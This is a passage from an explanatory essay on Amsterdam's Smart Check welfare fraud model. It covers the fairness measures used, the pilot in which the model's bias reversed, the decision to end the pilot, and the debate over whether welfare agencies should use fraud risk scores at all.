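share wrongly flagged = people in the group wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version of the model that show how much depends on this choice:

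| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, correctly or not | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If the groups really differ in how often they need an investigation, reducing one of these gaps can widen another.

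The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. The data scientists then gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less. This largely removed the model's difference by nationality, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

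In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications. Published accounts differ on whether the model replaced caseworkers or both screened the same applications, but they agree on the results. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

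Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed an investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13 even if the model treated both groups alike.

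The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot, and the city went back to relying on its caseworkers. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

### The case for ending fraud scores in welfare

Defenders of testing can call Smart Check a success, since the city found the faults early and stopped. Opponents of the pilot think the city should never have run it. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients, told the city to abandon the project. It argued that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city made some changes at the council's request, such as removing age from the model, but went ahead. City councillors heard about the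 pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that better engineering could not solve the problem. He said that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, and that correcting this could hide differences between neighbourhoods. He also questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do. Amnesty International, which documented the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, goes further and opposes any public-sector use of AI for decisions about people's lives in areas such as social services.

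Many recipients seem to share the campaigners' distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on research in which people on benefits rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and a hypothetical right of appeal did little to change their minds. A better sign-off or a successful experiment might therefore not make these systems acceptable to the people they affect.

The best objection is that Amsterdam went from a model with a known bias to caseworkers who were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that recipients had always said the old system discriminated. That is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency,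 but it doesn't settle how the city should choose whom to investigate.

It could check everyone, as it did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home. If 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, that would put 970 honest people through a visit. It could instead check 70 of the 1,000 at random, which would find about two of the frauds. Or it could investigate only on specific evidence, such as undeclared income in a bank statement, and accept that it would miss more. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

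Giving up a score may cost little money. There was never evidence that Smart Check could deliver its projected savings, and the direct savings from the UK advances model have been small. A more accurate score would be harder to give up, partly because early checks can also spare claimants from repaying money they have spent.

Ending fraud scores would not prevent some of the worst failures. Michigan's averaged wages, Robodebt and HMRC's travel records all led to accusations or suspensions without a risk score. To prevent similar failures, campaigners would also need rules on data matching and on how much an agency must prove before it stops someone's payments.
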